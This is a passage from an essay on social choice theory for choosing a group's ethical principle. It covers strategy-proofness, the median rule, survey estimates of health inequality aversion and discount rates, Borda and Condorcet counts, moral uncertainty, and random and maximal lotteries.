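Gibbard (1973) and Satterthwaite (1975) independently studied procedures that choose a single winner. If three or more principles can win, agents may hold any rankings, and chance plays no part, the only strategy-proof procedure is again a dictatorship. Under every other procedure, there is some profile of rankings in which an agent does better by lying about their own.

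One proof uses Arrow's theorem and starts by assuming that no agent can gain by misreporting its ranking. For each pair of principles, every agent moves both to the top of its ranking, keeping their relative order, and the procedure picks a winner. The results for all pairs form a group ranking. Because no agent can gain by lying, one can show that this ranking is consistent and satisfies unanimity and independence. By Arrow's theorem, a single agent dictates this ranking, and the same agent then controls which principle the procedure chooses.

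The theorem shows that in at least one case an agent can gain by lying, but not how often such cases arise or whether the agent would know enough about the other reports to take advantage of them. A procedure that is not strategy-proof can therefore still be hard to exploit in practice.

### Protecting the worst-served agent

A group worried about its minorities might want the procedure to be egalitarian. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (Botan, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) examines what a group must give up to achieve this when agents answer a set of logically connected yes-or-no questions. It measures an agent's dissatisfaction by the number of questions on which the group's answer differs from the agent's.

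The maximin and equity properties are both egalitarian criteria. The maximin property requires the group to make its least satisfied agent as satisfied as possible. The equity property requires it to make the gap between its most and least satisfied agents as small as possible, which recalls the principle that González-Pachón and Romero associate with Marx.

No rule can satisfy both maximin and equity. In one example, two agents answer six questions, and the logical connections between the questions leave only two possible compromises. The first differs from one agent's answers on one question and from the other's on three. The second differs from each agent's answers on four. Maximin selects the first compromise and equity selects the second, although the second is worse for both agents. Someone who wants to help the worst-off has little reason to accept equity as a criterion on its own.

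Both properties conflict with majority rule. If an egalitarian rule produces a compromise between two agents who disagree, adding any number of agents who share one of their views will not change it. In Example 1, averaging similarly let one egalitarian outweigh a thousand utilitarians. Protecting the agent furthest from the result can therefore give a small minority influence far out of proportion to its size.

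Both also conflict with strategy-proofness. Botan and colleagues prove this with a case in which a group answers six questions and can say yes to none of them, the first two, the first three, or all six. Suppose one agent wants none and another wants the first three. If both are honest, the group says yes to the first two, which is 2 answers away from what the first agent wants and 1 away from what the second wants. But if the second agent exaggerates by claiming to want all six, the best compromise is the first three, which is 3 answers away from each report and is what the second agent actually wanted.

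Botan and colleagues show that maximin does prevent two cruder kinds of manipulation: an agent can never gain by staying away, or by reporting the exact opposite of its views on every question. Staying away does not help because, if the others alone would choose something the agent also prefers, the group has no reason to reject that choice when the agent takes part. Rules that satisfy equity allow both kinds of manipulation. These results concern yes-or-no judgements, but they suggest that a group choosing a principle should not expect an egalitarian procedure to elicit honest reports.

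### Which assumption to give up

Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem each require all of their assumptions. Most proposals for choosing a principle can be understood as dropping one of these assumptions.

| Assumption given up | Kind of method | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may hold any ranking | The median, or majority voting, with single-peaked preferences | No guarantee if some preferences do not fit |
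| The group can compare any two principles | Choosing only where nobody objects | Often no decision |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The Borda count, convergence voting | The list of principles affects the result |
| Only rankings count | Scores, bargaining | Someone must make strengths of preference comparable |
| The same reports always give the same winner | Lotteries | Chance may select an unpopular principle |
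| The group needs a single principle | Applying several at once | The group must decide how to combine them |

Discussion also belongs with the first of these if it brings the agents' rankings closer to a common pattern. In the paradox above, agent Z ranks the middle principle last. If no agent does this, an odd number of agents with strict rankings cannot produce a cycle.

Giving up independence, or asking agents how strongly they hold their preferences, avoids Arrow's theorem but doesn't stop misreporting. Gibbard's version of the result covers any procedure that doesn't use chance and lets agents choose what to report, including one that asks for scores. Strategy-proof procedures are possible when preferences are single-peaked or when the procedure uses a lottery.

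Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, examines what happens if the group may leave some principles unranked relative to each other. He studies a theory on which moral facts consist in what a community of well-informed, rational and impartial advisors would prefer. He proves that if the advisors may rank more than two options in any way, only one rule satisfies anonymity, independence and two versions of unanimity. Under this "Unanimity Rule", one option is at least as good as another only if every advisor thinks so. In Example 2, all twenty agents prefer M to U, so M is better than U, but neither is comparable with E. The group could therefore rule out U, but the rule would give it no basis for choosing between M and E.

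Adler also raises a difficulty for relying on single-peaked preferences. Suppose a group wants to treat the same pattern of preferences the same way whatever the subject, and some of its other decisions allow every possible disagreement. It must use the Unanimity Rule for those decisions, and therefore for all the rest, even where majority voting would have worked. To keep majority voting for principles, the group must either accept different rules for different subjects or give up independence.

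Independence has some intuitive force. Adler points out that whether a policy for happiness is better than a policy for liberty should hardly depend on whether the government is also considering one for health. Still, he allows that one might reject independence because the Unanimity Rule leaves so much undecided. Rejecting it seems reasonable for a group that has to act, but someone must then justify the list of principles, because a different list could produce a different winner.

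### Is neutrality between principles a virtue?

Neutrality has seemed an obvious requirement so far. The argument for it is that the members disagree about principles and nobody is entitled to decide for the others. Baum calls this the procedural justification for using society's views, and quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that the programmers of a powerful AI "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else".

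But a neutral procedure treats bad principles the same as good ones. Suppose the list includes a principle that counts only the interests of property owners. If eleven of twenty agents favour it over egalitarianism, majority rule selects it, just as it would have selected egalitarianism if the numbers were reversed. Someone who thinks the property owners' principle is unjust will not regard this procedure as unbiased. Removing the principle from the list would prevent the result, but whoever removes it has judged between principles before the vote.

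Baum argues that no designer can avoid such judgements, because society has no single aggregate view waiting to be found. Somebody must decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them before the process starts. The process can revise these decisions later, but only under the rules it began with, as when men voted on whether women could vote. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, likewise describe the choice of an aggregation method as "a normative decision in its own right". (Their "neutrality" is a different criterion, under which adding a morally irrelevant consideration leaves an option's value unchanged.)

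Baum concludes that this weakens the case for using society's views and strengthens the case for building in a particular ethical view. The first conclusion is more convincing than the second, because all procedures involve moral commitments but some involve more than others. A designer who holds a fair vote between utilitarianism and egalitarianism assumes that both are acceptable and that the voters should count equally. Imposing utilitarianism requires assuming much more, and most egalitarians would find the vote easier to accept.

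Much of the dispute depends on what purpose the members' preferences serve. Trevorrow and Ajmeri draw on Robinson (2023), who distinguishes moral, compromise and epistemic solutions to moral disagreement. A moral solution applies a moral theory and largely ignores who believes what. If some theory is known to be right, there is no reason to be neutral about it. A compromise solution takes account of the members' differing views. Anonymity and neutrality are natural requirements for a compromise, because each member has a claim on the result and there is no reason to favor any principle apart from the members' views.

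An epistemic solution treats the members' views as evidence about which principle is correct, which makes both criteria doubtful. Adler notes that if preferences were only evidence of the moral facts, some people might have special expertise, and counting everyone equally would be unwarranted. Similarly, a strong independent argument for one principle could justify requiring more votes to reject it than to adopt it. Even unanimity is questionable, since a whole group can be wrong about a matter of fact.

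The epistemic approach has its own difficulty, which Baum raises about the "wisdom of the crowd". To claim that many people choose better than one, we need a standard for better results other than the crowd's own view. A group that disagrees about principles will probably also disagree about who the moral experts are. In such a group, neutrality is easier to defend as a way of living with disagreement than as a way of finding the right principle.

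## Can the median replace the mean?

A group can also order its members' reports from the most utilitarian to the most egalitarian and adopt the middle one. In Example 1 the reports are 1, 1, 1.5, 2 and infinity, so the median is 1.5. The group's choice stays the same whether the analyst writes infinity as 10 or 100, or works with 1/p, because the same report is in the middle each time. If the last agent reported 3 instead of infinity, the group would still adopt 1.5.

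The median needs only an order, not numbers, so it also works in Example 2, where the principles are ordered U, M, E. Nine agents name M and eleven name E. The tenth and eleventh of the twenty agents, in that order, both name E, so E wins.

### Why a majority supports the median

The main argument for the median assumes single-peaked preferences, meaning that each agent has a favourite point on the line and, on either side of it, likes points less the further away they are. Liking can fall faster on one side than the other, so an agent who favours 2 may prefer infinity to 1.5, or the reverse.

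The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that the median then beats every other point in a majority vote. For an odd number of agents, the proof runs as follows:

1. Call the middle report m, and compare it with any more utilitarian principle x.
2. The agent who named m prefers it to x. So does everyone who named something more egalitarian, because for them x lies on the same side as m but further away.
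3. These agents form a majority, since m is the middle report, so m beats x.
4. The same argument in the other direction shows that m beats any more egalitarian principle.

In Example 1, the value 1.5 beats both 1 and 2 by three votes to two. With an even number of agents, at least half support a middle report, so it can tie but never lose.

The median is also strategy-proof. An agent who finds m too egalitarian has already reported a lower point. Reporting an even lower one changes nothing, and reporting a point above m either leaves the result unchanged or raises it further. The agent at m already has its favourite. Under the mean, with 10 standing for infinity, the agent who favours 2 gained by reporting 1. Under the median, the same false report makes the reports 1, 1, 1, 1.5 and infinity, so the result falls from 1.5 to 1, which this agent likes less.

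Collusion doesn't help either. To pull the result down, at least one agent at or above m must report a value below m, and that agent ends up worse off. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), a survey, gives the general result that, with single-peaked preferences, any rule that individuals can't manipulate can't be manipulated by groups either. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that agents can hold any ranking.

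### Moulin's fixed votes

The plain median is one of many strategy-proof rules on a line. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules that use only each agent's favourite point. He found that every anonymous, strategy-proof and efficient rule of this kind takes the median of the n agents' reports and n − 1 fixed votes chosen by the designer. A rule is efficient if it never picks a principle when every agent prefers another. Without this requirement, there are n + 1 fixed votes.

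For five agents the designer places four fixed votes. Their positions can change the result in Example 1 completely.

| Fixed votes | Result |
|---|---|
| Four at 1 | 1 |
| Two at 1, two at infinity | 1.5 |
| One at 1, three at infinity | 2 |
| Four at 3 | 3 |
| Four at infinity | infinity |

Two votes at each end cancel out and leave the plain median. Four votes at 3 make 3 the winner unless all five agents want something lower or all five want something higher. In Example 1, 3 therefore wins even though nobody named it. Every rule in the table satisfies anonymity, unanimity and strategy-proofness, so these criteria do not prevent a designer from biasing the result.

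If one of the five agents is a complete egalitarian and the rest are complete utilitarians, the result is the lowest fixed vote. With two egalitarians, it is the next lowest, and so on up to four. By placing the fixed votes, the designer therefore decides how many egalitarians it takes to move the group and how far they can move it. By Moulin's theorem, these four results determine the result for every other set of reports.

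Neutrality limits where the fixed votes can go. If the rule must treat the two ends of the scale alike however the analyst reverses it, every fixed vote must sit at one end or the other, with the same number at each. That leaves only the plain median, which works only if the number of agents is odd. Four agents, for example, come with three fixed votes, which can't be split equally between the two ends.

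Without fixed votes, an even number of reports can have two different middle values, and the midpoint between them depends on the scale. For the reports 1, 1.5, 2 and infinity, the midpoint is p = 1.75 on the p scale but p = 1.71 on the 1/p scale. For 1, 1, infinity and infinity, it is infinity on the p scale, 5.5 if the analyst writes 10 for infinity, and 2 on the 1/p scale. Taking midpoints also rewards lying. In the first group, the agent who favours 1.5 can report 1, which moves the p-scale midpoint from 1.75 to exactly 1.5.

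Always taking the lower of the two middle reports avoids both problems but favours utilitarianism. Choosing between them by coin toss needs no scale and favours neither end.

### Eleven against nine

In Example 2 the median selects E, although nine of the twenty agents rank E last and all twenty rank M first or second. It would still select E if the other eleven barely preferred E to M and the nine thought E monstrous.

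An egalitarian might also object that the median is the p = 1 rule applied to the reports themselves, so the group has used a utilitarian method to choose between utilitarianism and its rival. The median does minimise the total distance to the reports, but Black's argument relies on majorities rather than distance, so someone can accept it without being a utilitarian. The complaint about the nine is harder to answer.

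Fixed votes offer a partial remedy if the designer spreads them evenly along the line. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) cites a proof that, for a one-dimensional budget decision, the resulting rule is the only anonymous, continuous and strategy-proof rule that is also proportional. If 55% of people want all the money to go to one use and 45% want it all to go to another, the rule divides it 55 to 45. On the 1/p scale for principles, a group of eleven complete egalitarians and nine complete utilitarians would get a value of 0.45, or a p of about 2.2.

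But the designer can't spread votes evenly without choosing a scale, because the line of principles has no obvious unit, as a budget does with money. In Example 1, evenly spread votes give p = 1.67 on the 1/p scale, 1.5 on the 1/p² scale and 2 on the 1/√p scale. A group that wants a strategy-proof rule of this kind must therefore choose between protecting its minority and getting a result that doesn't depend on the scale.

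### Preferences that do not fit the line

Some agents may prefer either pure principle to a blend. Someone could rank E first, U second and M last because they think that utilitarianism and egalitarianism each rest on a coherent argument and that p = 2 rests on none. Economists call such preferences "single-dipped" because they have a low point in the middle.

One agent that dislikes blends can undo both of the median's guarantees. In the three-agent voting paradox, X ranks U first, Y ranks M first and Z ranks E first, so the median is M. But X and Z, a majority, both prefer U to M. Z can also gain by lying, because naming U as its first choice would make U the median. The problem comes from mixing the two kinds of agent. If all agents disliked blends, the group could vote between the two ends, because everyone who voted for the winning end would also prefer it to any blend.

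Agents who judge principles by their results can prefer either pure principle to a blend, even if they have no theory about blends. Suppose five agents judge an action at 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. The consensus is 0.5 at p = 1, 0.58 at p = 2 and 0.5 again at p = ∞. An agent who wants a consensus of 0.5 would therefore prefer either pure principle (p = 1 or p = ∞) to p = 2.

How much damage this does depends on the group. In simulations with three alternatives, Niemi found that the majority's ranking was more likely to be consistent in larger groups and when more voters had single-peaked preferences. Feld and Grofman explain this pattern in *Partial single peakedness*. Saporiti (2006), in *Strategic voting on single-crossing domains*, shows that even if some agents rank the blend last, agents still can't gain by lying under median-type rules, provided they can be arranged in a row so that, for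 any two principles, all those who prefer the more egalitarian one are at the same end. The fixed votes must all sit at the ends of the line, so the designer can't install a favourite in the middle.

A more serious problem is that principles may not lie on one line. Suppose a group must decide how far to favour the worst-served member and how strictly to keep its promises, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Three agents want (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The median is 0 on both questions. But if agents prefer options closer to their favourite, the second and third would both choose (0.5, 0.5) over the median, because it is about 0.71 from their favourites and the median is 1 away.

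Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, note that Black's result fails with more than one dimension. As a substitute, they show that under certain conditions no rival can win more than 64% of the vote against the mean voter's favourite. A group could choose that favourite, but to find the mean voter it would first need a scale for every dimension.

Closely similar principles are less of a problem for the median. In the forest data of Salas-Molina and colleagues, for example, all values of p from 3 upwards have much the same effect, so an egalitarian has little reason to name 300 rather than 3. That arbitrary choice could move the mean a long way, but it affects the median only if the median falls in that range, where the exact value of p makes little difference.

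### Inequality aversion in health

Health economists have already used the median to choose an ethical parameter, Atkinson's inequality aversion parameter ε, which resembles p. At ε = 0 only total health matters, higher values give more weight to people with less health, and at infinity only the worst-off count.

*Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* (Robson, Asaria and colleagues, 2016) analysed an online survey with 244 usable respondents. Respondents were told that the richest fifth of the population could expect 74 years in full health and the poorest fifth 62. They then made seven choices between two programmes. Programme A always gave the rich seven more years and the poor three. Programme B gave the rich three more years and the poor eight in the first choice, and the gain for the poor shrank with each later choice. The point at which a respondent switched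 from B to A determined their ε.

The researchers took the median because ε is infinite for anyone who cares only about the worst-off. The median was 10.95, which makes a small health gain for the poorest fifth worth about seven times as much as the same gain for the richest fifth. About 27% of respondents went beyond caring only about the worst-off and would give up gains for the poorest to narrow the gap. No value of ε describes these respondents, so a mean would have to leave them out, but a median can include them by placing them at the top of the ranking.

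Robson and colleagues then applied the result to bowel cancer screening. A universal reminder would produce 4,000 extra quality-adjusted life years per 100,000 people, and a reminder targeted at the poorest would produce 3,850. The targeted reminder is the better choice if ε exceeds 8, as it does for the median respondent, whereas total health alone would favor the universal reminder.

In *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026) used nearly the same questions and found a median of 9.1 and much more polarised opinions.

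| Group | US respondents |
|---|---|
| Prefer gains for the rich | 144 |
| Maximise total health | 6 |
| Give extra weight to the poor | 91 |
| Care only about the worst-off | 19 |
| Would sacrifice gains for the poor to narrow the gap | 180 |

Only 35 of the 440 respondents gave the answer that corresponds to 9.1, and the next answer up corresponds to infinity. If 22 people had moved from below infinity to infinity or beyond, the median would have been infinite. If 15 had moved from 9.1 or above to a lower answer, the median would have been about 6.2. The median ignores how extreme the outer answers are, but when few answers are near the middle, it can change a lot if a few people move from one side to the other.

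The answers may be unreliable. The researchers excluded more than half of the 965 people surveyed because their answers were inconsistent. Of the 440 who remained, 286 chose the same programme all seven times, perhaps out of strong conviction or to finish quickly. Among the 104 who spent the longest on the questionnaire, the median was only about 4.5, which would have favoured the universal reminder in the English screening decision.

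Using the median protects the result from the analyst's choice of scale, but the result still depends on the questionnaire. *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, a systematic review of 15 studies, lists values of ε from 1 to 28.9. Robson and colleagues suggest that the highest estimate may be due to face-to-face interviews, finer answer categories and the lack of a video that encouraged people to think slowly. They also cite two Spanish studies in which the median respondent always chose Programme B, so there was no ε to report.

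### The social discount rate

Governments use a social discount rate to reduce the value of future costs and benefits when they assess long-term projects. One part of this rate, pure time preference, is an ethical parameter for how much less a person's welfare counts merely because it comes later.

Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, used 2,160 economists' answers about the right discount rate for climate projects. The answers ranged from −3% to 27%, with a median of 3% and a mean of about 4%. Weitzman averaged the present values that the rates imply, not the rates. This makes the combined rate lower for more distant benefits, as Freeman and Groom (2014) illustrate in *Positively gamma discounting* with two experts who favour 1% and 7%. Their combined rate is 4% for a benefit one year away, 1.7% for one a century away and 1.2% for one 400 years away. The expert who favours 7% gives distant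 benefits almost no value, so the other expert's view dominates the average. In Weitzman's survey, the combined rate falls from 4% to 1.27% over the same 400 years.

Averaging the rates would have given 4% at every horizon, so the result again depends on what the analyst chooses to average. The median avoids this problem because the economist with the median rate also has the median present value at every horizon, so the group would always discount at 3%.

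Freeman and Groom argue that the right method depends on what the economists meant by their answers. If they were forecasting interest rates, each answer adds information, and combining them properly gives a nearly constant rate. If they were expressing ethical views, more answers only give a clearer picture of the disagreement, and the group has a social choice problem, for which the median is one solution. Weitzman didn't make clear which he was asking for. Treating the answers as ethical views and averaging present values triples the estimated social cost of carbon compared with treating them as forecasts.

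In *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) examined the components of the discount rate separately, using 185 sets of numerical answers from experts on discounting. The recommended discount rate had a median of 2% and a mean of 2.27%. For pure time preference, the median was 0.5%, the mean 1.1% and the most common answer zero. When asked which discount rates they could accept, 77% of the experts accepted 2%, more than any other rate. This is better evidence for a compromise than the median alone, which does not show what the other experts think of it.

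Their data also show that when a parameter has several parts, a group that agrees to use the median must still decide whether to apply it to each part or to the whole. A standard formula for the discount rate adds pure time preference to the product of economic growth and a measure of aversion to inequality over time. The median answers are 0.5% for pure time preference, 1.6% for growth and 1 for inequality aversion, which give a discount rate of 2.1%. But applying the formula to each expert's own answers and taking the median of the results gives 3%.

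In *Discounting by committee*, Millner and Heal (2018) compared ways of combining the answers on pure time preference. The ordinary mean was 1.15%, the median 0.53% and the harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average of 1/x) about 0.00001%. They also modelled a series of committees that vote on how much of a public asset to consume, and proved that members' preferences are single-peaked in each vote. The result is the plan the median member would choose, and they conclude that a vote could produce a rate of about 0.5%.

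The proof assumes that members disagree only about time preference and that each committee votes only on current consumption. In *On discounting and voting in a simple growth model*, Borissov, Pakhnin and Puppe (2017) explain why the second condition matters. A plan for many years has many dimensions, so a vote on whole plans generally has no stable winner, even among people who differ only in how they discount the future. If they vote on one period at a time, there may be a median voter whose choice a majority supports.

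## Would a vote or a lottery over ranked principles be fairer?

A group can also hold an election in which each agent ranks the principles. This requires no line or common scale, but there are many ways to count the rankings. In Example 2, eleven agents rank the principles in the order E, M, U and nine rank them M, U, E, and four well-known counting methods do not all give the same result.

| Method | Winner | Count |
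|---|---|---|
| Plurality | E | First places: E 11, M 9, U 0 |
| Borda | M | Points: M 29, E 22, U 9 |
| Condorcet | E | E beats M by 11 to 9 and U by 11 to 9 |
| Kemeny | E | Disagreements: 18 with the order E, M, U, and 20 with the next best, M, E, U |

Plurality voting counts only first places. With three principles, the Borda count gives 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place. A Condorcet method compares the principles two at a time and picks the one that beats every other. If none does, it needs a further rule. The Simpson–Kramer method, for example, picks the principle whose worst defeat is the narrowest.

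Kemeny's method picks the group ranking that the agents disagree with least. For each possible ranking, it adds up the pairs of principles that each agent would put the other way round. If the group adopts the order E, M, U, the nine each disagree about two pairs, which makes 18 disagreements. If it adopts M, E, U, all twenty agents disagree about one pair each, which makes 20.

Kemeny's method minimises total disagreement, so it is the p = 1 rule applied to rankings. Minimising the largest disagreement instead would select the ranking M, E, U, because no agent would disagree with it about more than one pair, and M would win. To choose between these two versions, the group would have to decide whether to prioritise the total or the worst-served member, which is the same dispute it was voting on.

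### Should U affect the choice between M and E?

Borda selects M, but would select E if U were not on the list. Maskin (2024) argues in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that a third option should have this kind of influence, and uses an example with the same 55% to 45% split.

He argues that the position of the third option is evidence of how strongly people feel. The nine place U between M and E, which suggests that they see a larger gap between those two than the eleven, who rank E and M next to each other. Suppose each agent's three utilities are random numbers between 0 and 1. The average gap is then 0.5 between first and third choices and 0.25 between adjacent choices. If the group chose M over E, the nine would gain about 4.5 in total and the eleven would lose about 2.75.

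Maskin therefore replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives with a weaker condition. The group's order of two options may depend only on how each agent orders them and how many other options the agent places between them. He proves that the Borda count is the only continuous method that satisfies this condition, anonymity, neutrality and a few mild requirements.

The inference about strength assumes that an observer can't tell the options apart in advance. Maskin says this is reasonable when a society adopts a voting rule long before it knows what it will vote on. But a group choosing a principle usually has the list in front of it and can see that some principles are very similar. Suppose someone adds E′, a near-copy of E that every agent ranks just below E. E now gets 42 points and M gets 38, so E wins. Under this count, the eleven appear to care more about the difference between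 E and M than they did before, even though only the list has changed.

### Moral theories as voters

The philosopher William MacAskill defended the Borda count in 2016 as the answer to a different problem, which is how one person should act when unsure which moral theory is right. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord develop the proposal in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), treating moral theories as voters and the available actions as candidates. Each theory's vote has a weight equal to the person's credence in it, meaning how likely the person thinks it is to be true.

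They use voting because some theories only rank actions. On their reading of Kant, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which difference is larger. Other theories do measure such differences, but may not share a unit.

In one example from work on moral uncertainty, a judge is confident that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd outside will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She has 35% credence in a utilitarian theory that ranks conviction first, a retrial second and acquittal last. She has 34% credence in common-sense morality, which ranks a retrial first, acquittal second and conviction last, and 31% in a deontological theory that ranks acquittal first, a retrial second and conviction last. If she followed the theory she finds most likely, she would convict someone she believes is innocent. The Borda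 count instead gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, multiplied by her percentage credence in the theory. The retrial wins with 134 points, against 96 for acquittal and 70 for conviction, and it seems a much better answer than conviction.

A Condorcet method would also select the retrial. In *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill says he prefers the Borda count mainly because of a condition he calls Updating Consistency, which requires that raising one's credence in a theory not make the result worse according to that theory. Every Condorcet method violates this condition in some cases. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe a military commander who has four options, A to D, and some credence in each of five theories. The Simpson–Kramer method selects D. She then hears new arguments for the fifth theory, which ranks the options C, D, B,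 A, and raises her credence in it from 1/16 to 1/4. The method now selects B, which the fifth theory ranks below D. Under the Borda count, the same change moves the winner from A, which the fifth theory ranks last, to D, which it ranks second.

### From one uncertain person to a group

This objection to Condorcet methods also applies to groups. Suppose there are sixteen agents instead of sixteen units of credence, and one of them ranks the options C, D, B, A. If four more agents with the same ranking join, the winner changes from D to B, so the newcomers would have done better not to join.

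Other parts of the argument don't apply to the group. The judge has a reason of her own to order a retrial, because she thinks she may be wrong and the retrial is at least second best on every theory she takes seriously. A convinced egalitarian has no such doubts about E. If she accepts M, she does so out of regard for the other members, so the case for compromise has to rest on fairness rather than caution.

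The votes are also weighted differently. MacAskill's proposal weights each theory by credence, which should follow the evidence for that theory, while anonymity gives each agent one vote. In his proposal the theories also vote again on each new decision, so a theory that loses one vote may win a later one. Once a group elects a principle, the losing principles have no further influence.

The most serious difference is that people can misreport their rankings. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord acknowledge that critics often dismiss the Borda count because it is so easy to manipulate. They reply, correctly, that theories aren't agents and can't conceal their rankings, but this defense doesn't apply to a group of people. In Example 2, if eight of the eleven egalitarians pretend to prefer U to M, M falls from 29 points to 21 and E wins with 22.

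Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, tested the proposal using 51,122 people's answers to the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car with failing brakes should save. For each respondent, they counted how many of 13 choices fitted each of six principles, such as minimising human deaths or sparing pedestrians who cross legally. They then divided 100 votes among the principles in proportion to the average results and applied those votes to the dilemmas.

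They concluded that Borda voting seems to work well on average, but that the results depend heavily on how one formulates the principles. To apply the principle of maximising years of life, for instance, they had to assume that every child is 10, every adult 35 and every senior 60. The experiment is a weak test of the Borda count because each dilemma had only two options. The count therefore amounted to a majority vote with abstentions, and no option could win by being everyone's second choice.

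### Objections to the Borda count

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss a version of the duplication problem in which a runaway train is about to kill five people. Sophie can do nothing, flick a switch that diverts the train towards one person, or push a large man into its path. They score each action by taking the number of options a theory ranks below that action, subtracting the number ranked above it, and multiplying the result by Sophie's credence in the theory. Flicking the switch wins with 50 points to 40 for doing nothing. But if she can flick the switch to the left or to the right, with the same effect, doing nothing wins by 60 to 50.

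Their solution is to give each option a size and add up sizes instead of counting options. If flicking the switch has a size of 1/3, flicking it left and flicking it right might each have a size of 1/6. Doing nothing and flicking the switch then keep their earlier scores, and flicking the switch wins whether or not it is split into two options.

This works if there is a natural way to assign sizes, but there isn't one for principles, and the sizes can decide the result. In Example 2, M wins if U makes up more than a tenth of the total size, and E wins if it makes up less. Suppose U stands for all principles from p = 1 to p = 1.5. On the 1/p scale, that is a third of the line, so M wins. On the p scale, with 10 standing for infinity, it is about an eighteenth, so E wins. The group therefore still has to choose a scale, which a vote was supposed to make unnecessary.

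A second objection is that the Borda count ignores how strongly voters prefer one option to another, because it treats every step in a ranking as equal. A voter who thinks M is almost as good as E and a voter who thinks M is a disaster contribute the same points if their rankings are the same. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that they recommend the plain Borda count only for theories that provide only a ranking, and other methods for theories that measure how much better one action is than another. Their defence therefore depends on the ranking containing all the available information. That may be true of Kant's theory, but people can often say more about their preferences than a ranking shows.

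In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson describes sequences of choices in which a person who follows the Borda count at each step does worse, according to every theory they find at all credible, than if they had made the opposite choices. A group that elects one principle and then applies it consistently is less exposed to this problem, because it doesn't hold a new vote among theories at each step.

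A Condorcet method seems safer than the Borda count when people may dispute which principles belong on the list. Majority preferences can still form a cycle, and some people can get a worse result by voting than by staying away, but a principle that beats every rival one-on-one won't lose to any of them because someone added a near-copy. In *Convergence Voting* (2021), Bana, Jamroga and colleagues describe a method that they place between Borda and a Condorcet method.

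### Drawing a ballot

A lottery can give the nine agents in Example 2 reliable influence, which none of these votes does. Under random dictatorship, each agent writes down their favourite principle and the group draws one ballot at random. E has a 55% chance of winning, M has 45% and U has none.

No agent can gain by misreporting. If the group draws someone else's ballot, mine makes no difference, and if it draws mine, I get whatever I wrote down, so I should write down my true favourite. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that few other methods are strategy-proof in this way. His theorem covers methods in which agents rank the options without ties and the rankings determine each option's probability of winning. Every such method that is strategy-proof is a random mixture of procedures in which only one agent's ballot can affect the result and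 procedures that can only select one of two fixed options.

One method of the second type draws two principles at random and holds a majority vote between them. In Example 2, E would win two thirds of the time and M one third. But even if all twenty agents ranked E first, E would still lose a third of the time because it would not be drawn. Gibbard credits Hugo Sonnenschein with a corollary about methods that avoid this problem. If there are at least three options, and no option can win when everyone prefers another, the only strategy-proof methods pick one agent, by chance or otherwise, and adopt that agent's top choice. Anonymity then requires that every ballot have the same chance of being picked.

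The theorem assumes that agents are never indifferent. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015) show in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* that no extension of random dictatorship to rankings with ties is both efficient and strategy-proof, even under a much weaker definition of strategy-proofness. Ties between principles are likely, since many egalitarians won't care whether the group adopts p = 10 or p = ∞ if the two lead to the same decisions.

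Random dictatorship also ignores compromises. Suppose the nine were strict utilitarians who ranked the principles U, M, E. The lottery would select E or U and never M, although every agent ranks M second. If each agent values its favourite at 1, M at 0.9 and its last choice at 0, the lottery is worth 0.55 to the eleven and 0.45 to the nine, while M is worth 0.9 to all of them. Gibbard proved that any strategy-proof method with three or more options must allow such cases unless it makes one fixed agent a dictator. He called the methods that satisfy his theorem "grossly defective" as ways for a community to decide.

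### Maximal lotteries

Fishburn (1984) proposed a lottery that uses whole rankings, called a maximal lottery. It can be defined through a game in which two players each secretly name a principle. The player whose principle more agents prefer wins points from the other, equal to the difference in votes. A maximal lottery is a way of choosing a principle at random that, on average, never loses this game, whatever the opponent does. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that at least one exists, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that a computer can find one efficiently.

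In Example 2, a player who always names E can't lose, so the maximal lottery selects E with certainty. It randomizes only when no principle wins or ties every pairwise vote. Suppose three agents rank the principles U, M, E, three rank them M, E, U, and four rank them E, U, M. Then U beats M by a margin of 4, M beats E by 2, and E beats U by 4. In a three-way cycle like this, each principle's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so U gets 20% and M and E get 40% each. Random dictatorship would give U and M 30% each and E 40%.

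If we add a principle E′ that every agent ranks next to E, it has the same margins against U and M as E does, so it gives the players no new way to win. E and E′ together get the 40% that E had before, and E gets all of it if most agents prefer E to E′. Under random dictatorship, E and E′ would also get 40% between them, but only the four agents who rank one of them first would decide how to divide it, even if the other six disagreed.

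*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) proved that maximal lotteries are the only method that treats duplicates in this way and also satisfies "population-consistency", which means that if two separate groups would each choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they merge. Together, these conditions stop an organiser from influencing the result by padding the list with duplicates or dividing the voters into districts. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extended the proof to the standard model with a finite number of voters. It also showed that no method without chance can satisfy both population-consistency and even a weaker condition on duplicates. The Borda count, for example, satisfies population-consistency but fails the weaker condition. The uniqueness result requires an unlimited supply of possible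 options, so other methods may qualify if the group can only ever consider a fixed set of principles.

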